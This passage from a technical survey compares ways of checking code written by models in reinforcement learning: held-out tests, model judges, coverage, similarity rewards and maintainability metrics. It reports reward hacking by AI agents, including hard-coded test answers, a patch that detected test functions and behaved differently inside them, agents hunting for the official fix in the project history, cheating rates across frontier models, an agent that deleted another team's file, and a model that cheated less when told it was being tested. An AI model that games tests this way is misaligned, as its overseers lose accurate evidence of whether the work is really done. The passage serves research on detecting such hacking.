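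Two of the seven model judges made no mistakes on the sound problems, and GPT-5 made one, a false alarm. Gabor and colleagues conclude that judges detect clear cases very well and that held-out tests add little. The comparison includes only 12 true cases among 308 solutions. It may also overstate the judges' accuracy. People mainly reviewed solutions that a judge or another check had flagged, so a hack that every check missed would usually have counted as legitimate.

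SpecBench and EvilGenie reach different conclusions largely because they choose their held-out tests differently. Suppose the postage function came with ten tests, one for each whole-kilogram weight from 1 kg to 10 kg, and a developer held out three at random. A lookup table built from the other seven would almost certainly fail. FLOOR would pass all ten, because it is wrong only for fractions of a kilogram and the suite contains none. A random split therefore exposes memorised answers but misses any error that the full suite misses. FLOOR would fail if the developer instead kept whole kilograms visible and held out fractions. SpecBench splits its tests in a similar way, keeping single features visible and holding out combinations.

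The judge's task also differs. A judge can spot a table of stored answers in a short contest program by reading it. To find the fault in SpecBench's database, it would have to work out from thousands of lines of code that the grouping code cannot access columns from a join, whereas one test query reveals this. The EvilGenie result is therefore not a reason to drop held-out tests for large systems. Judges are more useful for determining how a program obtained its answers.

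Judges have also done worse at predicting what code will do. Rajan asked a model judge whether new tests would stop known wrong patches, then ran the tests. Even after Rajan filtered out tests that rejected the correct fix, the judge was still wrong in 16 of the 42 cases where it predicted success and running the code could check the prediction. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on judges or human inspection by planting loopholes in tasks, so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count for the planted loopholes, but not for any others.

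### Line coverage, branch coverage and overlap

Coverage measures which parts of a program run during testing:

line coverage = executable lines that ran / all executable lines

branch coverage = branch outcomes that occurred / all possible branch outcomes

An if statement has two branch outcomes, one for a true condition and one for a false condition. In SpecBench, "full coverage" means that the visible tests include combinations about as hard as those in the held-out tests. It does not refer to the share of lines that run.

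Coverage overlap compares two test suites. If A is the set of lines that the visible tests execute and B the set that the held-out tests execute, then

coverage overlap = number of lines in both A and B / number of lines in A or B or both

This is a Jaccard ratio, which measures how similar two sets are. It is 1 if both suites run exactly the same lines and 0 if they share none, and the same formula works for branch outcomes. SpecBench, EvilGenie and Rajan's audit do not use coverage overlap to detect hacking, so they provide no standard definition. The choice of formula matters because other reasonable choices, such as dividing by the size of the smaller set, give different numbers.

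One might expect special-casing to show up as low overlap, since code written for the visible tests should lie idle during the held-out ones. This works only if the special cases are separate lines of code. LOOKUP keeps them in a table on a single line. The following version gives the same price for every weight but uses a chain of conditions:

```python
# LOOKUP AS AN IF-CHAIN
def postage(w):
    if w == 2:
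        return 7
    if w == 4:
        return 11
    return 5
```

The visible tests run all five lines of its body. The held-out weights, 2.5 kg and 3 kg, match neither condition, so the held-out tests skip the lines that return 7 and 11 and run the last line. The next table gives the measures for all the candidates, counting only lines inside the function and ignoring lines that contain only "else".

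| Program | Correct for every weight | Lines run by visible tests | Lines run by held-out tests | Line overlap | Branch overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFERENCE | yes | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | no branches |
| LOOKUP | no | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | no branches |
| FLOOR | no | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | no branches |
| LOOP | yes | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LOOKUP as an if-chain | no | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
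| TANGLED | yes | 12 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

LOOKUP and FLOOR have complete coverage and complete overlap, like REFERENCE, although both compute wrong prices. The if-chain has low overlap, but so does TANGLED, which is always right. TANGLED's overlap is low because it handles parcels of different weights in different branches, as many legitimate programs do. Rewarding high overlap would not help either, because a model could raise its score by moving special cases from conditions into a table.

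Coverage is more useful for finding gaps in the tests. If a line never runs, the tests cannot have checked it. None of the five tests runs TANGLED's last four lines, which handle parcels over 4 kg. A developer or an agent that sees this in a coverage report can add a test at 5.5 kg. But a line can run and still be wrong. In SpecBench's database, single-feature tests could run every line of the code for joins and for groups without revealing that the two fail together.

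### How often test suites accept wrong code

A test suite's coverage does not show whether its tests would fail if the code contained a mistake. Mutation testing can check this by introducing a mistake deliberately. Changing "ceil" to "floor" in REFERENCE produces FLOOR, which still passes all three visible tests, so the suite cannot detect this rounding error despite having 100 percent line coverage.

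Rajan tested the real test suites of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks by asking a model to write patches that would pass a task's tests without solving the problem. The model saw the bug description, the tests the patch had to pass and the first 30 lines of the correct fix. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the correct fix on further inputs, and counted a task as hackable if any passing patch behaved differently from the fix.

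| Attacking model | Tasks that accept a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where the difference affects an input stated in the bug description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the correct fix (average of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the stricter measure, because two valid fixes can differ on inputs that nobody specified. The rates also depend heavily on the attacker, so no single rate measures how weak a suite is. One accepted patch to the astronomy library Astropy checked which function had called it and behaved differently inside two particular test functions.

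Running the patches beside the correct fix also prevented false alarms. When Sonnet 5.5 did not see the correct fix, 31 percent of its "exploits" that passed the tests were actually that fix. For a small bug, repairing the code may be the shortest way to pass the tests.

Newer benchmarks have similar weaknesses. SWE-bench Pro V2's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring tasks. Rajan then found hacks for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. In one, a program that was supposed to rewrite database queries was just a table of the 16 tested queries.

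A test suite that would accept wrong patches may receive few of them. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches that five leading models had submitted to DeepSWE, another benchmark of repository work, and model reviewers confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9 percent. The share was higher in training data, where reviewers judged 2.3 percent of sampled patches to be wrong in one public collection of rewarded attempts and 5.4 percent in another. Rajan treats most of these figures as lower bounds because the extra inputs can miss differences. The results suggest that wrong fixes are a small but real part of what such training rewards.

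Stronger tests are hard to produce. In the same audit, a model wrote new tests to block the known exploits, and 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result rejected the correct fix. Using such tests in training would penalize correct code. Rajan therefore accepts a new test only if the correct fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it. For the training data of SWE-agent-LM-32B, this process yielded a working test for 290 of 324 wrong patches.

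This method could produce a test for LOOKUP or FLOOR but never for TANGLED, which returns the same prices as REFERENCE.

### Cheating rates of current models

Held-out tests also miss agents that obtain a correct answer improperly. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models unseen problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover it, mostly on the hardest problems. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, and others inspected the version-control system's stored files or searched the whole file system for a newer copy of the code. If an agent had succeeded, the copied fix would have passed both visible and held-out tests, and only a record of the agent's actions would have revealed the copying.

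The most recent comparison across developers is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table takes some of the tracker's figures directly and others as reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

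| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates measure cheating, not how hard the code is to maintain. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files and deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is a serious fault, but it doesn't show how the agent would structure a program. An agent that always wrote code like TANGLED could score 0 percent on this benchmark, and one that often cheats might write tidy code when it does solve the task.

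Small differences in the table mean little because the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The difference between 4 percent and 50 percent is too large to be chance, but it applies only to the scenarios Gray Swan chose. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

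An agent's instructions and surroundings also affect how often it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated.

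Some models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) describes a small experiment, which they call tentative, in which they added a line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

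## What syntax-tree matching and embedding similarity can detect

Many training problems come with a reference solution, such as the patch that a project's developers accepted, and a reward can compare the model's code with that solution. The comparison doesn't require running the code, so it takes little compute and works even where no tests exist. Unlike tests, which check what a program returns, the comparison depends on the structure of the code, and it scores TANGLED below REFERENCE. But it scores LOOP even lower, although LOOP is correct and easy to read.

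### Matching subtrees

A parser first turns each program into an abstract syntax tree (AST), which represents its grammatical structure. At the top of REFERENCE's tree is the return statement. Below that is an addition, which joins the number 5 and a multiplication, and the tree continues in this way down to w and 1. A subtree is a node together with everything below it. The software lists the subtrees of both programs and counts how many of the reference's subtrees also occur in the candidate:

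AST match = matched subtrees / all subtrees of the reference

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, made this count part of a score for comparing systems that write code. They drop the leaves of the tree, which hold the names of functions and variables, because renaming a variable doesn't change a program's structure. In one of their examples, the reference has 21 subtrees and the candidate matches 13 of them, an AST match of 61.9 percent. The full score is a weighted sum:

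CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × weighted BLEU + γ × AST match + δ × data-flow match

BLEU comes from machine translation and measures how many short word sequences two texts share. The weighted version gives more weight to a programming language's keywords, such as "return". In the worked examples, all four weights are 0.25.

The data-flow match compares graphs in which each link records where a variable gets its value. The score is the share of the reference's links that also occur in the candidate. Ren and colleagues show why this match is needed with a function that should compute the mean of an array. The candidate returns x where the reference returns y, so its result is wrong, but its AST match is 100 percent and its BLEU score is 95. The data-flow graphs differ because the returned values come from different variables.

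Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned these counts into a training reward. Their system, PPOCoder, used

reward = test result + AST match + data-flow match − β × D

The test result is +1 if the program passes every test, −0.3 if it fails at least one, −0.6 if it crashes and −1 if it doesn't compile. The term D penalises moves away from the original model, as in GRPO.

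### Turning programs into vectors

A program can also be described by a vector, which is a list of numbers such as how many loops, calls and additions it contains. The usual way to compare two vectors u and v is to compute the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u_1 × v_1 + u_2 × v_2 + …) / (length of u × length of v)

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For vectors of feature counts, the cosine ranges from 0, when two programs share no features, to 1, when they have the same features in the same proportions.

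Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, compute two cosines. For the text, they count runs of one, two or three tokens and give less weight to runs that many programs contain, a scheme called TF-IDF. For the tree, they count the types of node and the pairs of parent and child types, and add the tree's maximum depth. The two cosines are then combined:

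similarity = 0.3 × text cosine + 0.7 × tree cosine

### The postage programs against their reference

The table below applies AST matching and the tree cosine to the postage example. Here, both measures compare only the function bodies, treating all names as the same and all constants as the same. A single name or constant doesn't count as a subtree, so REFERENCE has six subtrees.

| Program | Correct for every weight | AST match | Tree cosine |
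|---|---|---|---|
| REFERENCE | yes | 6/6 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FLOOR | no | 6/6 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TANGLED | yes | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.67 |
| LOOKUP | no | 0/6 = 0.00 | 0.63 |
| LOOP | yes | 0/6 = 0.00 | 0.58 |

FLOOR gets a perfect score because "ceil" and "floor" are both just names. The data-flow match doesn't detect the difference, since the only variable in either program is w, which comes straight from the function's argument. The different word would slightly lower Ouyang and colleagues' text cosine, but the tree cosine makes up 0.7 of their score, so FLOOR cannot get less than 0.70. LOOP could not get more than 0.71 even if its text matched perfectly, and its text is very different.

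LOOP has no subtree in common with REFERENCE because it adds up the price step by step instead of using a formula. It therefore ties with LOOKUP on AST match, although only LOOP is correct, and it ranks last on the tree cosine.

TANGLED scores higher than LOOP because it contains pieces of the reference's formula, and neither measure penalizes it much for repeating them. The AST match divides by the number of subtrees in the reference, so extra code in the candidate doesn't lower the score. If a model pasted REFERENCE's formula below LOOKUP's return statement, where it would never run, the AST match would rise from 0 to 1.00. The cosine depends on proportions, so three copies of a block contribute in the same direction as one copy. This is a serious weakness if the aim is maintainability, because repeated code is one of the main reasons TANGLED is hard to change.

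LOOKUP's low AST match depends on the reference being a general formula. Some real tariffs are tables, and a good reference solution for them would be a table too. The comparison also fails if the reference is badly written. If the developers had merged TANGLED, TANGLED would score 1.00, and REFERENCE would match 2 of its 31 subtrees and score 0.06.

A low similarity score is still a fair reason for someone to read the code. In SpecBench, for example, Codex's table of stored results would have looked very different from any real compiler's source. A long patch that matches the official fix almost word for word may be a copy. A match on a short patch is weak evidence of copying, because Rajan found that a model often reproduced the correct fix for a small bug without having seen it. Rewarding similarity would also encourage an agent to look for the official fix, since a copy would get the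 highest possible score.

### What learned embeddings add

The vectors in the table come from simple counts. An embedding model is a neural network trained to give related programs similar vectors, so in principle it could detect that LOOP and REFERENCE do the same job.

In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 14 embedding models. To check what information the vectors contain, they trained small classifiers to predict either the type of algorithm a program uses or who wrote it. They then looked at which programs had the most similar vectors, checking, for example, whether a Python program's closest neighbours in other languages dealt with the same kinds of problem. Finally, they edited programs without changing their behaviour and measured how far the vectors moved.

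The models that kept more information about style and structure tended to be worse at recognising programs with the same function. Models that performed similarly at retrieval could also react very differently to the same edit. Sun and colleagues conclude that no representation yet serves every purpose.

This trade-off is a problem for a maintainability reward. An embedding that responded only to function would give both LOOP and TANGLED high scores. One that responded to implementation could separate TANGLED from REFERENCE, but it would also lower LOOP's score for being different. The distance from the reference doesn't show whether the candidate is better or worse written in either case.

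It is also unclear whether learned embeddings would catch FLOOR. The edits in this study didn't change what the programs do, so it measured how the models react to harmless changes, not small errors. Predicting the type of algorithm doesn't settle the question either, because a program can use the right algorithm and still round the wrong way.

### Training on similarity alone

The best-known use of similarity as the main reward is Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*. They wanted to train a model on real GitHub issues, but tests on whole repositories are expensive to run and many projects have no working test environment. A wrongly formatted answer earned −1. Any other answer earned the similarity between its patch and the patch that the project had merged, which they computed with a standard Python tool for comparing sequences:

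similarity = 2 × M / T

M is the number of matching elements, and T is the total number of elements in both sequences. Comparing the return lines of FLOOR and REFERENCE character by character gives an M of 31 and a T of 69, for a score of 0.90.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B with GRPO for 1,600 steps. When given the files that needed changing and one attempt at each issue in SWE-bench Verified, the model fixed 34.8 percent of the issues, up from 5.4 percent before training. Much of that gain came from formatting, because the original model produced a correctly formatted edit only 12.2 percent of the time. A fairer comparison is with a version fine-tuned on synthetic solutions, which formatted its edits about equally well and fixed 29.6 percent. To reach the paper's headline result of 41.0 percent, the system generated 500 patches for each issue and ran up to 30 generated tests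 to help choose one.

Partial credit was essential because real patches are too varied for a model to reproduce exactly. When Wei and colleagues rewarded only exact matches with the merged patch, the average reward was still close to zero at the end of training. The main objection to the method also comes from this variety. The researchers acknowledge that the reward may discourage the model from exploring different solutions that work equally well. The training data came from about 11 million merged changes, filtered with some noise accepted, so the reward also reinforces whatever habits those developers had.

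Ouyang and colleagues ran a more direct comparison. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on 1,438 hard problems, using one of five rewards at a time: correct format, valid syntax, a static analyser's score, similarity to the reference, or the share of tests passed. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder, write from left to right, as most language models do. The other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which start from a fully masked answer and fill it in over many steps.

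The table shows the percentage of problems that each model solved on its first attempt, before and after training on the similarity reward. MBPP contains short Python exercises like those in HumanEval, and LiveCodeBench contains more recent contest problems.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4 → 86.6 | 82.5 → 83.9 | 29.7 → 28.0 |
| Seed-Coder | 84.8 → 84.1 | 85.2 → 86.8 | 33.4 → 33.6 |
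| DiffuCoder | 65.2 → 68.9 | 70.1 → 68.8 | 13.4 → 7.1 |
| Dream-Coder | 70.1 → 64.0 | 76.5 → 77.0 | 17.4 → 18.8 |

Ouyang and colleagues also used versions of HumanEval and MBPP with extra tests. Across all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, training on similarity improved 9 results, worsened 10 and left 1 unchanged. Training on the test reward improved 12, worsened 7 and left 1 unchanged, which is better but still not very reliable.

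Most of these changes are small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so Qwen2.5-Coder's drop amounts to three problems, and the researchers used a single random seed. DiffuCoder's fall on LiveCodeBench, from 13.4 to 7.1 percent, is harder to attribute to chance. Its score fell much less when it trained on easy problems (to 12.6 percent) or medium ones (to 11.8 percent). On HumanEval, the pattern was reversed, and training on hard problems gave the best result. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that similarity training helped DiffuCoder with problems close to its training data and hurt it on unfamiliar ones.

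Computing the similarity reward took about as little time as checking syntax, whereas running tests roughly doubled the training time of the two left-to-right models. Those models also wrote shorter answers under the similarity reward, probably because the reference solutions were concise. The study measured only correctness, so it is unknown whether the code became easier to maintain.

### Combining similarity with tests

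Similarity makes more sense as a shaping signal, which is extra feedback that helps a model learn when the main reward is too sparse. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, similarity can still rank the attempts, and a program that resembles the reference solution is often closer to working than one that doesn't.

PPOCoder provides some evidence for this. Shojaee and colleagues trained a small model, CodeT5, with different parts of their reward and tested each version on MBPP.

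| Reward used in training | Problems solved on first attempt | Programs that compiled |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.4% | 50.1% |
| Test result | 16.4% | 71.2% |
| Test result and AST match | 18.3% | 90.2% |
| Test result and data-flow match | 21.2% | 75.4% |
| All three | 26.1% | 96.5% |

The two matching terms together added almost 10 points to the share of problems solved. However, half of the original model's programs did not compile, and current models are much better at writing valid code. When Ouyang and colleagues added a similarity reward to a combination of their other four rewards, Qwen2.5-Coder improved from 87.2 to 90.9 percent on HumanEval but fell from 30.8 to 29.7 percent on LiveCodeBench. PPOCoder's gain may therefore not carry over to stronger models.

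If we ignore the penalty D, PPOCoder's reward can be higher for a program that fails a test than for one that passes them all, because it adds the matching scores to the test score. A program that fails a test but matches the reference perfectly earns −0.3 + 1 + 1 = 1.7, while one that passes every test but matches nothing earns 1. If the tests included a parcel of 2.5 kg, FLOOR would fail and still earn 1.7.

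*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) uses weights that avoid this. Its reward gives 0.60 for passing all tests, 0.30 for AST similarity and up to 0.40 for correct formatting and code that compiles and runs. Only programs that pass can earn a further 0.20 for speed. A correctly formatted program that passes therefore earns at least 1.00, while a failing program earns at most 0.70. The paper's main experiments compare ways of normalising the combined reward, so they don't show how much the AST term contributes.

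Even with safe weights, similarity decides the outcome when every program passes. Under the test reward alone, the five postage programs all have an advantage of zero. Suppose a developer adds 0.30 × AST match to that reward and trains with ordinary GRPO. The advantages become:

| Program | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| REFERENCE | 1.30 | +1.18 |
| FLOOR | 1.30 | +1.18 |
| TANGLED | 1.10 | −0.29 |
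| LOOKUP | 1.00 | −1.03 |
| LOOP | 1.00 | −1.03 |

Training now makes FLOOR more likely and discourages LOOP as strongly as LOOKUP. Reducing the weight from 0.30 to 0.03 would hardly change the advantages, because the AST match is the only source of variation in this group and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight.

Masud and colleagues recommend giving execution results priority over similarity. When tests are sparse, they advise using similarity only for shaping, and they warn against sums in which a high similarity score can make up for a failed test. When nothing can be run, they accept similarity as a reward but not as evidence of correctness. They also ask researchers to report how well a proxy's ranking agrees with real outcomes whenever both are available. AST match would fail that check in the postage example, because the two wrong programs average 0.50 and the three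 correct ones average 0.44.

Their advice on gating, which means giving credit for similarity only to programs that pass, would deny FLOOR that credit once a test caught it. It would not help LOOP, because the similarity score would still favour whichever correct program looked most like the reference.

### Other ways to use a reference

Some training methods have neither tests nor a reference. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) creates a substitute from the model's own answers. The model first cleans up a prompt that contains errors and writes 64 programs for the cleaned version. The method then replaces the names that each program defines with placeholders and groups programs with identical syntax trees. A program from the largest group becomes the target. The model then answers the original prompt, and half of its reward depends on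 how closely the text of its answer matches the target.

Yang and colleagues report consistent gains on three benchmarks with deliberately corrupted prompts. But the most common program may be wrong. Suppose 20 of the 64 programs share one mistake and the other 44 are correct but fall into four groups of 11, each with a different structure. The faulty program would become the target because the method counts correct solutions with different structures separately.

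In a few tasks, matching the reference does establish correctness. *AiXapply* (2026) describes small models that merge a suggested edit into a complete file without changing anything else. This task has one right answer, so the reward can check whether the merged file has the same tokens as the expected file. Any different design would be a mistake, so the problem with LOOP doesn't arise.

*CROCODIL* (2026) uses the developer's patch only to judge how large an edit should be. The size D of an edit is (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1), and the reward is

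R = 1 / (1 + α × D_model / D_developer)

where α controls how steeply the reward falls. With α = 1, an edit as large as the developer's earns 0.50 and one with three times its D earns 0.25. A different design of the same size earns as much as a copy, which removes the bias against alternatives. But a tiny edit that fixes nothing earns close to 1, so the term needs a correctness check beside it. It also measures only the size of a change, and a small change can still leave the code harder to understand.

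## Measuring maintainability with formulas, analysers and model judges

A comparison with a reference solution penalises LOOP just for being different, so developers who want to reward maintainable code often score each program without a reference. They use formulas that count features of the code, static analysers that look for broken rules, and language models that read the code and rate it. These scores can add information that tests lack. Kadam cites a study of C# tasks in which correctness and structural quality were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.075, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

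### Complexity formulas

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of decisions in a piece of code plus one. Radon's *Introduction to Code Metrics*, the documentation of a free Python tool, lists what counts as a decision. Each "if", "elif", "for", "while", "and" or "or" adds 1. An "else" adds nothing, because the decision happens at the "if". REFERENCE has no decisions and scores 1, LOOP scores 2, and TANGLED, with three ifs, scores 4.

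LOOKUP also scores 1, so cyclomatic complexity flags TANGLED but cannot distinguish LOOKUP, the hack, from REFERENCE, the solution. REFERENCE selects its output with the built-in function "max" and LOOKUP selects its output with a table, but the formula doesn't count either kind of selection, so both one-line programs get the same score.

Cognitive complexity is a newer measure from SonarSource, the company behind the analyser SonarQube. It adds 1 for each break in the straight-line flow of the code, and 1 more for every level of nesting around an "if" or a loop. TANGLED's three nested ifs add 1, 2 and 3 points, and its three elses add 1 each, for a total of 9. Flattening the same branches into a chain of "elif" would cut the score to 4 and leave cyclomatic complexity unchanged. Kadam cites a meta-analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 code snippets, in which higher cognitive complexity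 went with longer reading times and lower ratings for understandability. Results were mixed on whether people understood the code correctly.

Duplication is the share of lines that belong to a block that occurs more than once. If three matching lines count as a block, 11 of TANGLED's 20 lines are duplicated. Most tools set a minimum block length to avoid coincidental matches, so they may miss blocks this short.

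The Maintainability Index combines several counts into one score. Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister proposed the original in 1992 and fitted its constants to large projects at Hewlett-Packard, as Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill recount in *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024). Radon's version is

MI = max(0, 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L + 50 sin √(2.4 C)) / 171)

- V is the Halstead volume, N × log₂ η. N is the total number of operators (such as "+" or "return") and operands (variables and constants), and η is the number of different ones.
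- G is the cyclomatic complexity.
- L is the number of lines of source code.
- C is the percentage of comment lines, converted to radians.

The body of REFERENCE has six distinct operators, including its two function calls, and five distinct operands, so V is 11 × log₂ 11, or about 38. With G = 1, L = 2 and no comments, the index is 82. The table applies the same counting rule to the other programs. Tools count operators differently, so their exact values would differ.

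| Program | Correct for every weight | Cyclomatic complexity | Cognitive complexity | Maintainability Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFERENCE | yes | 1 | 0 | 82 |
| FLOOR | no | 1 | 0 | 82 |
| LOOKUP | no | 1 | 0 | 82 |
| LOOP | yes | 2 | 1 | 71 |
| LOOKUP as an if-chain | no | 3 | 2 | 71 |
| TANGLED | yes | 4 | 9 | 54 |

All three measures rank TANGLED last, which neither the tests nor the similarity scores did. They also give LOOKUP and FLOOR the best marks in this group, so they are useless without a check on correctness. The usual grade thresholds are too low to flag TANGLED, which gets the top grade from both Radon and Microsoft. Radon gives an A to any index above 19, and Microsoft's version, which leaves out comments, shows green from 20 upwards.

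### The comment term

The scaling of C, the comment percentage, matters because the formula uses a sine, which rises and falls. Radon treats the percentage as an angle in degrees and converts it to radians, so 10 percent becomes 10 × π/180, or 0.175, and the comment term adds 17.6 points to the final index. The converted term is positive for any nonzero share of comments and peaks at about 59 percent. Without the conversion, the term subtracts 28.7 points at 10 percent comments and adds 23.6 at 30 percent. A few more comments could then raise or lower the score sharply.

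This mistake is easy to make. *CVeDRL* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula in the reward for a model that writes tests, as part of an estimate of how difficult the tested code is. The paper describes C only as the percentage of comment lines and does not mention radians. The constant also varies between versions of the formula. It is 2.46 in the source code of kimun, another metrics tool, and 2.4 in Radon's documentation, though this hardly changes the result.

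Even when scaled correctly, the term is not a good measure of documentation. Adding a comment line with any content above every line of TANGLED would raise its index from 54 to 83, slightly above REFERENCE without comments. Radon's documentation calls the index "still a very experimental metric" and says it should be taken less seriously than the tool's other measures.

### Complexity or length

The index mostly measures length. Doubling the number of lines (L) lowers it by 6.6 points, doubling the volume (V) lowers it by 2.1, and adding one decision lowers it by 0.13. Of the 28.5-point difference between REFERENCE and TANGLED, 21.8 points come from the number of lines, 6.3 from the volume and 0.4 from the decisions.

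Cyclomatic complexity has a similar problem, because longer programs usually contain more decisions. *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) reports about one decision for every four executable lines in a long-established software library. The two measures were so closely related (adjusted R² = 0.925) that the paper compares them to noisy readings of the same temperature in Fahrenheit and centigrade.

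The standard way to find out whether a metric adds anything to length is partial correlation, which *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) describes. Let x be the metric, y an outcome such as the number of faults, and z the logarithm of the number of lines. If r_xy is the ordinary correlation between x and y, the correlation that remains after removing the effect of length is

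(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

Suppose complexity correlates with faults at 0.50 and with length at 0.96, and length correlates with faults at 0.52. The numerator of the partial correlation between complexity and faults, controlling for length, is 0.50 − 0.96 × 0.52, which is less than 0.001. Complexity therefore adds almost nothing to length as a predictor of faults. In an older study that the paper cites, most of a well-known set of metrics for object-oriented code were no longer associated with faults after controlling for length.

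*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with versions that three families of language models wrote from the functions' descriptions. The generated functions had roughly half as many lines and half the cyclomatic complexity. The researchers attribute their better Maintainability Index scores to shorter length, not better engineering. After controlling for size, they found little signal in the complexity metrics.

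Length matters to maintainers because a longer program gives them more to read. But generated functions can be short because they leave out error handling or unusual cases, and a reward for low complexity would be higher for these functions.

### What analysers report

A static analyser compares code with a list of rules. Pylint, for Python, gives the line and the name of the rule for each violation, such as "unused-variable". SonarQube covers many languages and assigns each rule one of five levels of severity. Radon does not check such rules and only computes metrics. To compare programs of different sizes, researchers usually divide the number of findings by the amount of code:

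findings per thousand lines = 1000 × findings / lines of code

Pylint has rules against two of TANGLED's faults, the unused flag and the needless "else" after a return statement. TANGLED breaks the first rule once and the second three times, which gives 200 findings per thousand lines, while LOOKUP breaks neither. Kadam measured between 21 and 29 maintainability findings per thousand lines in single attempts by four current models. None of TANGLED's four findings concerns its main fault, the repeated pricing rule.

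The density is unstable for short programs, since a single finding in a two-line function amounts to 500 per thousand lines. It also falls when a program is padded with unnecessary lines. Twenty harmless extra lines would halve TANGLED's density without fixing anything, so Kadam also reports the number of findings per solution.

SonarQube also estimates how long its findings would take to fix. It divides that time by the estimated time to write the code, which it sets at 0.06 working days per line, and converts the ratio into a letter grade. A ratio of up to 5 percent gets an A, and one above 50 percent gets an E. By this estimate, TANGLED's 20 lines would take 1.2 days to write, or 576 minutes in eight-hour days. If each of the four findings took five minutes to fix, the ratio would be 20/576, or 3.5 percent, and TANGLED would get an A.

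A single rule can account for much of an analyser's total count. Improta and colleagues counted 429,247 Pylint findings in Python functions written by people and 185,110 in those written by OpenAI's model. Of the human findings, 202,259 came from one rule against using parts of a class that programmers mark as internal by starting their names with an underscore. Developers of large projects often use such parts on purpose. Without that rule, the human total falls to about 227,000, so the gap between the original totals is weak evidence that people write much worse code. In C, most of the findings about how functions connect came from a rule against neighbouring parameters of the same type, a pattern found throughout the language's standard library.

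In the generated Python code, the typical fault was instead an unused function argument. The three models left between 33,000 and 213,000 arguments unused, compared with 27,000 in the human versions. The researchers suspect that the models copy parameters from the description and then fail to use them. An unused argument can mislead a maintainer, so it is more than a style problem. But a total that combines these findings with the underscore findings mostly reflects which rules the analyser's developers chose to include.

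### How analysers compare with expert ratings

Borg and colleagues compared SonarQube, Microsoft's Maintainability Index and Code Health, a score that the company CodeScene computes from design faults such as duplication and oversized classes. They tested all three on 304 Java files from a dataset that 70 professional developers had rated for maintainability, with at least three experts rating each file. Code Health matched the best machine-learning model trained on these ratings and did better than the average expert. Microsoft's index was moderately accurate, while SonarQube often flagged files that the experts considered maintainable. Borg and co-author Tornhill work for CodeScene, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

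Some of the accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look. The average expert had an F1 score of 0.88, where F1 combines the share of files called maintainable that really are (precision) with the share of maintainable files that the rater finds (recall). But 78 percent of the files were maintainable. Someone who called every file maintainable would have a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 1, which also gives

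F1 = 2 × 0.78 × 1 / (0.78 + 1) = 0.88

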